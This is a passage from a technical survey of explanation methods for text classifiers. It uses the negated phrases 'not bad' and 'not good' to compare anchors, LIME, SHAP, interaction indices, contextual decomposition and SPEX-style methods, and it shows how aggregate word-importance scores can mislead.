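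A search that kept only one candidate rule at a time could not undo a bad choice, such as passing over a word that may look weak on its own but is useful in combination with others. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore kept the ten best candidates in each round. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### Why the widest coverage means the shortest rule

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the anchors software that accompanies the 2018 paper. By default, the software replaces each word outside the rule, independently with probability one half, with a placeholder for "unknown word", whereas the 2018 paper describes swapping in similar words. The software also looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, without calculating coverage to choose between rules.

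If the software makes copies this way without fixing any words, a copy contains one given word half of the time, two given words a quarter of the time, and k given words with probability 1/2ᵏ. Coverage therefore depends only on the number of words in the rule, so the shortest rule also has the widest coverage.

The equivalence does not hold for real reviews, where the shortest rule may not cover the most reviews. A rule with one rare word, such as "exquisite", may apply to fewer reviews than a rule with two common words. A user who wants to predict the classifier's output for new reviews needs to know what share of real reviews a rule covers.

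In Lopardo and colleagues' main example, a classifier predicts that a restaurant review is positive. The review calls the menu and the food great, the service "not bad" and the prices fine. The anchor consists of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The paper defines coverage here as the share of reviews in the dataset that contain all four words, and 12% is surprisingly high when the reviews average 11 words. If coverage is instead measured over altered copies of the review, any rule with four words that each occur once has a coverage of 1/16, or about 0.06.

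### What the theory predicts for simple models

Lopardo and colleagues analyse a version of the search that tests every possible rule, applied to classifiers that use TF-IDF weights. They show that for a linear classifier on long texts, the anchor contains only words that push towards the predicted class, added in order of the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's rarity factor. If "not" has a negative coefficient, it should never appear in the anchor of a positive prediction. An anchor with "not" and "bad" for a positive review is therefore some evidence that the model combines the words.

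A word's appearance in an if-then rule, or anchor, is only weak evidence that the model relies on that word, because the actual software takes shortcuts. Lopardo and colleagues built a logistic regression in which the word "indie" had a coefficient of zero and explained one of its predictions 100 times. "Indie" still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors.

Confident predictions are a bigger problem. If a long review is full of praise, replacing half of its words rarely changes the class, so almost any single word qualifies as an anchor. The software then picks one more or less at random. An enthusiastic review that contains "not" could have that word alone as the anchor for its "positive" prediction. Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap between each anchor and the words that the theory predicts, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). For a logistic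 regression on film reviews, the average overlap was 0.32 over all positive predictions and 0.59 over those with a probability below 0.75. On Yelp reviews, the averages were 0.35 and 0.80.

Repeated words can produce an even stranger rule. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" exactly when a review contains both "not" and "bad", and a review has one "bad" and five uses of "not". If the rule contains only "bad", the prediction changes only when the software replaces all five uses of "not", which happens in one copy in 32. The precision is 97%, so the anchor is "if 'bad' is present, the prediction is positive". With four uses of "not", the precision would be 94% and the rule would need both words. The rule is accurate for copies of this review, but a user who applies it to "This movie is bad" will get the prediction wrong.

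### LIME and anchors on the same classifiers

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* tested LIME and Anchors on a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". The test review contained all three words. LIME gave its highest score to "good" and smaller positive scores to "not" and "bad". The anchor was "good" alone, since that word is enough for a positive prediction. The paper also notes that the anchor would be the same for a classifier that checks only for "good", so a user would never learn from it that the model also has a rule about "not" and "bad".

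Another classifier returned "positive" if a review contained both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". A review that used each of the four words once had two correct and equally short anchors. Each run returned only one of them, "not" and "bad" in some runs and "very" and "good" in others.

The same paper used logistic regressions to test whether explanations find the words that contribute most to a prediction. It compared the words in each anchor, and an equal number of LIME's top words, with the model's own ranking. An overlap of 1 is perfect:

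| Reviews | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: anchors | Seconds: LIME | Seconds: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 3.83 |
| Films (IMDB) | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 33.87 |

The test favours LIME, because LIME estimates each word's contribution while an anchor only needs enough words to secure the prediction. But the test does show that an anchor is a poor guide to which words matter most, particularly in long reviews.

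### The rule depends on the replacements

The pair of rules for "not bad" and "not good" requires an explainer that swaps in other adjectives. If the explainer only deletes words, removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", for which the toy model's output is 0.40, still negative. "Not" alone then has a precision of 100%, and the anchor becomes "if 'not' is present, the prediction is negative". The anchor for "not bad" still needs both words, because "not" and "bad" are each negative on their own. Both anchors apply to "not bad", where they contradict each other.

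For TF-IDF classifiers, the software's default placeholder has the same effect as deletion, because they ignore words that were not in their training data. Other classifiers may react to the placeholder unpredictably, and Mihaila and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME's broken fragments. Alibi's *Anchors* page lists three replacement options: the placeholder, similar words of the same type, or words that a language model considers likely in that position. When Lopardo and colleagues used a language model on 50 restaurant reviews, the search took ten times as long and found longer anchors. Before relying on a rule about "not", a user should therefore check whether it still holds with a different replacement method.

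An anchor with high precision can still fail on very similar texts. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) tested whether anchors hold for every small change to the remaining words, rather than for 95% of random changes. They represented each word as a point in a space where words with similar roles lie close together, and drew a box around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours. Verification software then checked whether any combination of points in these boxes could change the prediction.

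| Network and data | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that always hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is stricter than the one anchors are designed to meet. The boxes also contain many points that correspond to no real word, so a failure doesn't prove that an actual sentence breaks the rule. The experiments used only 40 texts. Still, the results show that a precision of 0.99 is not close to a guarantee. La Malfa and colleagues can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it hold throughout the boxes, which makes the rule longer.

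Their method also exposed a mistake about negation. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They attribute the error to the network treating "not" as a sign of criticism rather than as a reversal of "dreadful". A rule can reveal such a mistake when it includes the word responsible.

### Word order, close calls and conflicts

The search that produces the rule about "not" and "bad" changes only the other words and leaves these two in their original positions, so its copies of "This movie is not bad" never include "This movie is bad and not even funny". Readers naturally apply the rule to any text that contains both words, including that sentence, which satisfies the rule as written but is clearly negative. A more specific condition, such as "'not' comes directly before 'bad'", would exclude it. Ribeiro and colleagues used conditions of this kind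 for a program that labels parts of speech, for example "if the previous word is a determiner, 'play' is a noun", but their rules for sentiment list only words.

Anchors can also become too long to be useful. When a prediction is close to the boundary between two classes, almost any change can reverse it, so the rule has to fix most of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.57 to a person earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction has nine conditions, and the data has only twelve features. The researchers suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases, although users may still apply its scores too widely.

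However, even a near-tie between classes can produce a short rule with 100% precision. Suppose a classifier scores each half of "not bad, but not good either" as the toy model would and averages the scores. The output is (0.85 + 0.15)/2 = 0.50, so a tiny difference elsewhere in the model decides the class. If the result is just above 0.50, "not" and "bad" from the first half form an anchor with 100% precision when the explainer deletes words, because the second half is already as negative as it can be and deleting any of it can't lower the output. If the result is just below 0.50, the anchor is "not" and "good" from the second half, also with 100% precision.

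Two nearly identical outputs would therefore produce opposite rules, and both rules would seem certain. Neither would show the user that the review is balanced. Scoring the two uses of "not" separately would show this better, because one score would be positive and the other negative.

The sentence also satisfies both of the original 2018 rules, which predict different classes for it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely because each rule has high precision. They recommended alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold if a conflict occurs. But each rule's precision was measured on copies of its own sentence, and those copies would rarely contain both phrases. Later experiments on tables of data found overlapping rules for every dataset and model tested.

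### What a rule leaves out

An anchor records only whether the class stays the same. If an altered copy of "not bad" has an output of 0.51 instead of 0.85, it counts as unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a failure. The rule therefore doesn't show how strongly "not" affects the output.

The rule also leaves out the direction of each word's effect. In the toy model, "bad" lowers the output by 0.40 on its own, yet it belongs to the anchor for a positive prediction. The rule shows that "not" and "bad" together are enough for that prediction, but it doesn't show that "not" is what makes it positive. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked when "not" has a positive influence on sentiment. Their rule doesn't answer that question, because the prediction might have been positive without "not". To find out, a user still has to remove the word and run the classifier again.

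### Anchors for language models

Computing time is a serious obstacle to using anchors with large language models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) explained the sentiment predictions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for short film reviews. The original anchor search took an average of 513 seconds per review, so explaining all 2,100 reviews in their test set would take about 12 days. The anchors contained 4.34 words on average and covered 10% of the altered copies.

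Their solution is to reuse rules from earlier searches. The program stores each rule early in its search, when the rule is still short and has a precision of about 80%. For a new sentence, the program looks for a similar stored sentence and replaces each word in that sentence's rule with the closest word in the new one. A rule about "best" might become one about "nice". The search then adds words until the rule reaches 95% precision on copies of the new sentence.

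This reduced the average time to 59 seconds, with slightly longer rules (5.39 words) and a coverage of 9%. On another set of film reviews, the time for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, fell from 270 to 59 seconds. The method seems well suited to the "not" example, because a stored rule about "not" and "bad" could be changed into one about "not" and "good" that predicts the new sentence's class. But Yu and colleagues set out to make anchors faster, and the final rules have the same limits as before.

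*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) applies if-then rules to language models that search a collection of documents before answering. Its rules concern whole documents instead of words. In one example, a medical assistant keeps recommending an ineffective treatment for Long COVID, and the program finds that it does so whenever it receives a certain one of the three documents found by the search. Unlike an anchor, the rule must hold for every combination of the other documents, so the program has to check all four combinations that include the suspect one.

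Rorseth and colleagues also look for rules about absence, such as "if this document is missing, the model recommends an effective treatment". A pair of such rules for words could fill one of the gaps in the film review example, with one showing that keeping "not" and "bad" always gives a positive prediction and the other that removing "not" always gives a negative one. Their search starts with all the documents and skips any smaller set that can no longer yield a valid rule, but in the worst case it must still test every combination. Ten documents would then take 1,024 runs of the model, and the words of a long review would take impractically many.

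## Do scores for word combinations solve the problem?

Scores for word combinations show the strength and direction of each word's effect, which an anchor leaves out. Each word gets a score for its effect on its own, and each combination gets a separate score for the effect its words have only when they appear together.

### The toy model without a sign change

The following table splits the toy model's outputs in this way, measuring every effect from the empty text:

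| Part of the output | "not bad" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" on its own | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Adjective on its own | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Both words together | +0.85 | −0.65 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The totals match the model's outputs exactly, and "not" now has the same score in both sentences, −0.10. LIME with equal weights and SHAP gave it opposite scores, +0.325 and −0.425, because they split each joint effect between two words and added half of it to the −0.10. The classifier still treats "not" differently in the two sentences, but the difference now appears in the table under "not bad" and "not good".

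"Bad" also has a negative score again, whereas SHAP gave it +0.025. Readers can now work out the effect of removing "not" from "not bad". This removes the word's own score of −0.10 and the pair's score of +0.85, so the output falls by 0.75. The split also distinguishes models A and B, which had identical SHAP scores for "not bad". In model A, each word scores −0.40 on its own and the pair scores +0.90, while in model B each word scores +0.40 and the pair scores −0.70.

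### Integrated Hessians

Another method, Integrated Hessians, calculates the joint effect of two words from a neural network's gradients. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced it as an extension of Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method that scores single words.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way, it measures how steeply the output f changes with each feature. A feature's score is its average slope multiplied by the distance it has moved:

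φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In text, the features are the numbers that represent each word inside the network, and the method adds up the scores of all the numbers belonging to a word. To apply it to the toy model by hand, let n and b rise from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present):

f(n, b) = 0.50 − 0.10n − 0.40b + 0.85nb

At a fraction α of the way, the slope for "not" is −0.10 + 0.85α. Its average is −0.10 + 0.425 = +0.325, the same as the SHAP score.

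The score φᵢ is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. The result measures how much word j contributes to the score of word i. For two different words, it is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the slope for one word changes as the other word appears. In the toy model it is 0.85 everywhere, and the average of αβ is 1/4, so Γ is 0.85 × 1/4 = 0.2125. Γ counts twice, once for the effect of "bad" on the score of "not" and once for the reverse, so the pair gets 0.425. Subtracting Γ from a word's original score gives its main effect, which is 0.325 − 0.2125 = +0.1125 for "not" and −0.1875 for "bad".

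These scores satisfy completeness, meaning that all the main effects and pair scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. In the toy model, 0.1125 − 0.1875 + 0.425 = 0.35, which is 0.85 − 0.50.

With Integrated Hessians, the main effect of "not" still changes sign, from +0.1125 in "not bad" to −0.2625 in "not good". The method assigns only half of the joint effect to the pair and leaves a quarter with each word, so a word's main effect still includes some of the other word's influence. Completeness doesn't prevent this because it only guarantees the total of the scores.

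Another problem is that many networks consist of straight pieces joined at corners. A straight piece has a second derivative of zero, so the formula would score every interaction as zero. Janizek and colleagues solve this by rounding off the corners before calculating the scores, which doesn't require retraining the network.

### "This movie was not bad"

Janizek and colleagues tried the method on a sentence almost identical to the 2018 example. They compared two sentiment classifiers, both trained on film reviews from the SST dataset. One was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already been trained on a large body of text. It classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence. The other was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words and had been trained only on the reviews. It classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence.

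The pair scores suggest why. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" itself had a negative score. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". Janizek and colleagues offer this difference as one reason DistilBERT classified 91% of the validation reviews correctly and the convolutional network 82%. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with a single sentence and didn't measure how much of the accuracy gap comes from negation.

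A positive interaction between "not" and "bad" doesn't prove that a model has learned negation. Janizek and colleagues found positive interactions between the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", even though DistilBERT classified the sentence as negative. Its confidence was already 99.81% for "a bad movie" and rose only to 99.84% with all four adjectives. When the output can hardly fall any further, each extra negative word lowers it by less than it would alone, and the difference appears as a positive interaction.

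The logistic regression that matched the toy model on single words has the same problem. Its joint effect for "not bad" is 0.07 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.07, although each word lowers the model's output. To distinguish negation from this flattening, a reader also needs to know whether adding "not" to "bad" raises the output. Flattening can shrink the effect of a negative word but can't reverse it, so it is unlikely to explain DistilBERT's confident positive prediction.

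### Competing definitions of a joint effect

Integrated Hessians is one of several ways to define scores for word combinations. The best-known alternatives extend Shapley values from single words to groups. The Shapley interaction index, from 1999, averages the joint effect of two words over all sets of the other words in the sentence. Its scores for single words are ordinary Shapley values.

"Not bad" has no other words to average over, so the pair gets +0.85. The single words keep their SHAP scores of +0.325 and +0.025, which already include that 0.85. The three scores add up to 1.20, but the output rises by only 0.35, from 0.50 to 0.85.

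*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that this double counting can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs. It proposes an index whose scores do add up. If the explanation scores only single words and pairs, a word's own score is the effect of adding it to the empty text, and everything else goes to the pairs. For the toy model, this index gives exactly the split at the start of this section.

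| Definition | "not" in "not bad" | "not" in "not good" | "not" + "bad" | "not" + "good" | Scores add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.85 | −0.65 | Yes |
| Shapley interaction index | +0.325 | −0.425 | +0.85 | −0.65 | No |
| Integrated Hessians | +0.1125 | −0.2625 | +0.425 | −0.325 | Yes |

Each pair gets the same sign under all three definitions, but only the Shapley–Taylor index removes the sign change in the single-word score for "not". Under the other two, someone who reads only the single-word scores could still conclude that "not" is scored inconsistently.

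Mathematics alone doesn't settle which definition is best. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), the Shapley interaction index is the only one that meets one list of reasonable requirements, and the related Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that meets a slightly different list. Neither list requires the scores to add up to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that requirement and drop the requirement that a pair's score equal the change in one word's Shapley value when the other word goes from always absent to always present. A report of a joint effect therefore has to name the definition used, just as a report of a LIME score has to name the bandwidth.

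### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, an earlier method that dealt with negation in LSTMs, the type of network used in the 2018 film review example. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the network's internal numbers.

After each word, contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's internal state into a part β, which comes only from a chosen phrase, and a part γ, which involves other words. The LSTM multiplies some of its internal signals together at each step, and the method expands these products into terms. A term goes to β if all its factors come from the phrase, and to γ otherwise. After the last word, β gives the phrase's contribution to the classification.

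To isolate negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the parts from the whole:

negation interaction = score("not bad") − score("not") − score("bad")

In the toy model, measured from the empty text, this is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.40 = +0.85, the familiar joint effect.

Murdoch and colleagues applied the formula to negated phrases of fewer than ten words in SST, where people had labelled the sentiment of each phrase. Negated negatives like "isn't a bad film" and negated positives like "isn't very interesting" had interaction scores towards opposite ends of the range for all interactions. When they instead scored the phrases by deleting words and recording the change in output, the two groups' scores overlapped around zero.

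This is the best evidence that an LSTM can learn the pattern in the 2018 example. It comes from a different network with the same design and a similar task, whose interaction scores for negation had the signs a person would expect. The evidence is indirect because the labels describe what people think of the phrases, not how the network works. But the network classified 87% of reviews correctly, so its handling of phrases probably resembles people's fairly often.

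The method also avoids the odd scores that other methods give to adjectives. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four other methods, including Integrated Gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

Contextual decomposition is itself an approximation. The network passes its signals through curves, and the method must divide each curve's output among several inputs. It does this by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be added. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out another source of error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with the surrounding words. Janizek and colleagues tested a later version, designed for other networks, on artificial data with known interactions, and its rankings of individual inputs had almost no correlation with the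 true rankings. By 2020, nobody had adapted the method to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models.

In the same test, Integrated Hessians and the exact Shapley interaction index had near-perfect rank correlations of 0.99 when the true interactions were products of two features, but the correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.27 when the interactions were minimums and maximums. A method that performs very well on simpler interactions can therefore still give unreliable pair scores for individual inputs.

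### Long inputs to language models

The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text:

| Words in the text | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 10,586,800 |

Measuring every joint effect exactly in "This movie is not bad" takes only 32 runs of the classifier. A 400-word review has too many word combinations to examine one by one, even if we count only pairs. Until recently, methods that didn't rely on a particular type of network could handle only about 20 features.

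Progress came from observing that few combinations matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large and most are close to zero. A program that finds the large ones can skip the others.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a technique from telecommunications. Their program masks different sets of words and records the model's output for each. It treats the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words, and each term changes sign whenever one of its words is masked or restored. Across a carefully chosen series of masks, every combination produces its own pattern of plus and minus signs. An algorithm designed to recover messages from noisy signals uses these patterns to identify the important combinations.

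The SPEX paper uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although each sounds negative on its own. SPEX instead attributes the positive effect to the two words together.

SPEX works with up to about 1,000 features. With 100 features, there are 79 million combinations of up to five, but SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score only single words.

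*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs tenfold. If a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. In tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80% of the combinations obtained by removing one feature from an important combination were also important. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains a set of trees to reproduce the language model's outputs on masked copies of the text, then reads the combinations from the trees. On average over four datasets, including one of film reviews of 256 to 512 words, it reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a weighted sum over single features.

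*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest method, ProxySHAP. It also trains trees, but calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from them directly and much faster. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the previous best method for large numbers of runs, often by orders of magnitude.

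The trees only approximate the model, so ProxySHAP can also estimate and correct the remaining error. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of runs should be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest combination. For a 400-word review, that means far more than 400 runs for pairs, which is feasible, but far more than 160,000 for groups of three. Scores for larger combinations in long texts therefore depend heavily on how well the trees approximate the model.

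These advances make joint effects practical to compute, but they don't remove the ambiguity about single words. Like SHAP scores, SPEX's terms are averages over masked versions of one text. In the toy model, "not" contributes +0.16 to the output in "not bad" and −0.21 in "not good". Butler and colleagues provide formulas for converting these terms into other definitions, including effects measured from the empty text, so a user can obtain a consistent score for "not". The improvements of 15% to 25% also apply to predictions for masked copies of the explained text, not for other texts.

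### Do language models treat "not" and an adjective as a unit?

The methods above compare inputs with outputs or break down a network's calculation. *How Language Models Process Negation* examines what negation does inside language models, which provides an independent way to check whether a joint score describes something that happens inside them.

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could generate candidate animals and suppress the amphibians, or it could first construct a representation of "not an amphibian" and use that to find an answer such as "mammal". Only the second mechanism treats the negated phrase as a unit.

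The researchers looked at the attention outputs in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B and listed the words that each output promoted (made more likely) or suppressed (made less likely). The promoted words included "solid" for the phrase "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers then used another language model to check the lists. Promoted words related to the negated phrase appeared in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original concept appeared in more than 30%. The researchers conclude that the models both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, but rely more on construction.

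That supports giving "not" and the word it negates a joint score. But the comparison between 80% and 30% is less decisive than it looks. An example counted if a single related word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers, and many more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", so construction would have scored higher even if both mechanisms were equally strong. Switching off attention in the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, which is better evidence.

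A model can treat a combination of words as a unit and still give the wrong output. On 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, six open models preferred the correct answer in 92–97% of cases without the negation but only 45–58% with it. A typical mistake was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. The paper attributes the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words commonly associated with the prompt. Disabling this attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69% when the best layer for doing so was chosen for each model.

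Joint scores calculated from outputs combine these competing processes into one number. A weak interaction between "not" and "bad" could mean that the model never combined the words, or that it combined them correctly but a later shortcut outweighed the result. The experiments tested factual completions, not sentiment, so they show that such units exist in language models but not how strongly they affect a film review's score.

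### The choice of baseline

The consistent score of −0.10 for "not" depends on measuring both sentences from the empty text. Suppose an explainer still deletes "not" when it is missing, but fills the place of a missing adjective with another one:

| Missing adjective | "not" in "not bad" | "not" + "bad" | "not" in "not good" | "not" + "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | −0.10 | +0.85 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
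| "good" or "bad", equally often | 0.00 | +0.75 | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| The opposite adjective | −0.75 | +1.50 | +0.75 | −1.50 |

In the last row, "not" changes sign again, but in the opposite direction from LIME. Adding "not" lowers the output for "not bad", where the baseline is "good", and raises it for "not good", where the baseline is "bad". All the totals are still correct. A word's own score stays the same across sentences only if they share a baseline, and its size still depends on which baseline they share.

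In practice, a shared baseline is hard to guarantee. Kang and colleagues replace missing words with a mask symbol, so a five-word review has a baseline of five masks and a six-word review has a baseline of six. A model may respond differently to these two baselines, and "not" could then have slightly different effects on them. For their DistilBERT baseline, Janizek and colleagues used the representation that normally stands for empty space after a text ends. When no single baseline seems natural, they average over many baselines taken from the training data.

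Deleting everything makes the score consistent, but it does so by removing every realistic context. The −0.10 is the change in output when the one-word text "not" replaces an empty text, which no reviewer would write. Larger combinations make the problem worse, because the joint effect of k words is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs. For five words, that is 32 outputs, many of them for broken fragments. If each is off by 0.02, the errors can add up to 0.64. Kang and colleagues chose their plus-and-minus terms partly because joint effects measured from the empty text amplify such noise.

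### Context wider than a pair

Negation often involves more than two words. Suppose the toy model also accepts the word "just", which has no effect in shorter texts. For "not just bad", however, the model returns 0.05, since a reviewer who writes that usually has further complaints. "Not" and "bad" still have a joint effect of +0.85, but the three words together have an additional joint effect of −0.80, which lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.05.

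If the explanation stops at pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index divides the three-word effect of −0.80 equally among the three pairs. The pair "not" and "bad" gets 0.85 − 0.27 = +0.58, and each pair that includes "just" gets −0.27. "Not bad" therefore has a strongly positive score in a text that the model rates as very negative. This is the original problem again, because a three-word effect is divided among pairs in the same way that a two-word effect was divided between words. A pair's score can even change sign between sentences if the three-word effect has the opposite sign to the pair's own effect and is more than three times as large.

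Allowing larger combinations fixes this example, and SPEX can find them. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the usual form of the puzzle, which is easier to see from the four words together than from "trolley" alone.

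However, there is no natural limit on the size of the combinations to score. Integrated Hessians scores only pairs, although applying its formula repeatedly could in principle extend it to larger combinations. The internal evidence doesn't suggest a limit either, because language models can negate phrases of several words as a unit, such as "located near the ocean".

### How many scores can a person read?

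A twenty-word sentence has 20 single-word scores and 190 pair scores. Although most combinations score close to zero, Butler and colleagues still needed about 200 terms to describe a model's behaviour on one input without losing accuracy. They acknowledge that word combinations are harder to interpret than single words, and Kang and colleagues warn that working through them by hand can be slow.

Showing only the largest scores, as LIME does, is riskier for combinations. Joint effects often cancel part of the single effects, so neither makes sense without the other. In the toy model, someone who saw the baseline of 0.50, the −0.10 for "not" and the +0.85 for the pair, but not the −0.40 for "bad", would calculate an output of 1.25, which is impossible for a probability.

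Someone who wants to know only whether "not" and "bad" work together in one review doesn't need the full list. Four runs are enough, on the review itself and on versions that leave out "not", replace "bad" with a neutral word, or do both:

f("This movie is not bad") − f("This movie is bad") − f("This movie is not long") + f("This movie is long")

All four sentences are grammatical, and the formula shows the baseline. The difference between the first two outputs also shows whether "not" raises the score, which would rule out mere flattening. But the user has to suspect this pair beforehand, and the answer may change if "long" isn't neutral to the model.

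## Can explanations of many sentences be combined into one statement about a word?

Someone who has to approve a sentiment classifier wants to know how it treats "not" in general, beyond two film reviews. LIME or SHAP can explain thousands of reviews automatically, but the scores still have to be combined. A simple average hides the fact that "not" gets a positive score in some reviews and a negative score in others, and a summary that shows this requires someone to decide which uses of the word to group together.

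### Averages and absolute values

In the toy model, "not" scores +0.325 in "not bad" and −0.425 in "not good". The two scores nearly cancel, so their average is −0.05. The average over many reviews depends on the mix of reviews. If about 57% of them were "not bad" and the rest "not good", the average would be zero. With a larger share of "not bad", it would be positive, even with the same classifier.

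Dropping the signs before averaging stops the scores from cancelling. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools offer the mean absolute value of a feature's local scores as a "makeshift" global score. For "not" this gives 0.375, which correctly marks the word as important. But a word that scored +0.375 in every review would get the same result. Reporting the mean as well would help, because a mean near zero beside a large mean absolute score shows that the word scores positive in some sentences and negative in others. It doesn't show which sentences have which sign.

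Absolute values can also produce a poor ranking of words. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compares three ways of combining LIME scores, all based on absolute values. The measure from the original LIME paper is the square root of the sum of a word's absolute scores. Average importance divides that sum by the number of texts in which the word has a score. Homogeneity-weighted importance reduces the original measure for words whose scores are spread evenly over the predicted classes.

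To test the rankings, they deleted the highest-ranked words from each text and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used an LSTM trained on sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp and a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. On both tasks, the original LIME measure did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few deletions. The sum in the LIME measure grows with every occurrence of a word, so it favours common words. A word that scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 reviews gets an importance of 3.2, while a word that scores 0.40 in each of ten reviews gets 2.0. Average importance worked slightly better than the homogeneity-weighted version on sentiment but worse on the newsgroups.

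In the toy model, "not" has scores of similar size in a positive and a negative prediction, so the homogeneity weighting would remove more than 99% of its importance if the dataset also contains words that occur in only one class. This is useful when searching for words that identify a topic, but here it nearly eliminates the word that determines both predictions. The weighting also ignores signs, so it would penalise a word that scored +0.30 in every review if half of those reviews were classified as negative for other reasons.

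### How LIME chooses representative reviews

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used their importance measure to choose a few explanations for a person to read, a procedure they called submodular pick. It first explains every review in a dataset and calculates each word's importance. It then repeatedly selects the review whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet in any selected explanation. Finding the best possible selection would take too long, but this search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible total importance.

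Suppose the dataset consists of "not bad", "not good" and "dull", and the toy model treats "dull" like "bad":

| Word | Scores | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| not | +0.325 and −0.425 | 0.87 |
| dull | −0.40 | 0.63 |
| good | +0.075 | 0.27 |
| bad | +0.025 | 0.16 |

The procedure first selects "not good", which is worth 0.87 + 0.27 = 1.14. "Dull" would then add 0.63, but "not bad" would add only 0.16 because the selection already covers "not". A person with time for two explanations would see "not good" and "dull", so the only score they would see for "not" is negative.

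Treating positive and negative scores for "not" as separate items would fix this example. In the second step, "not bad" would then add 0.73, more than "dull", so the person would see "not" with both signs.

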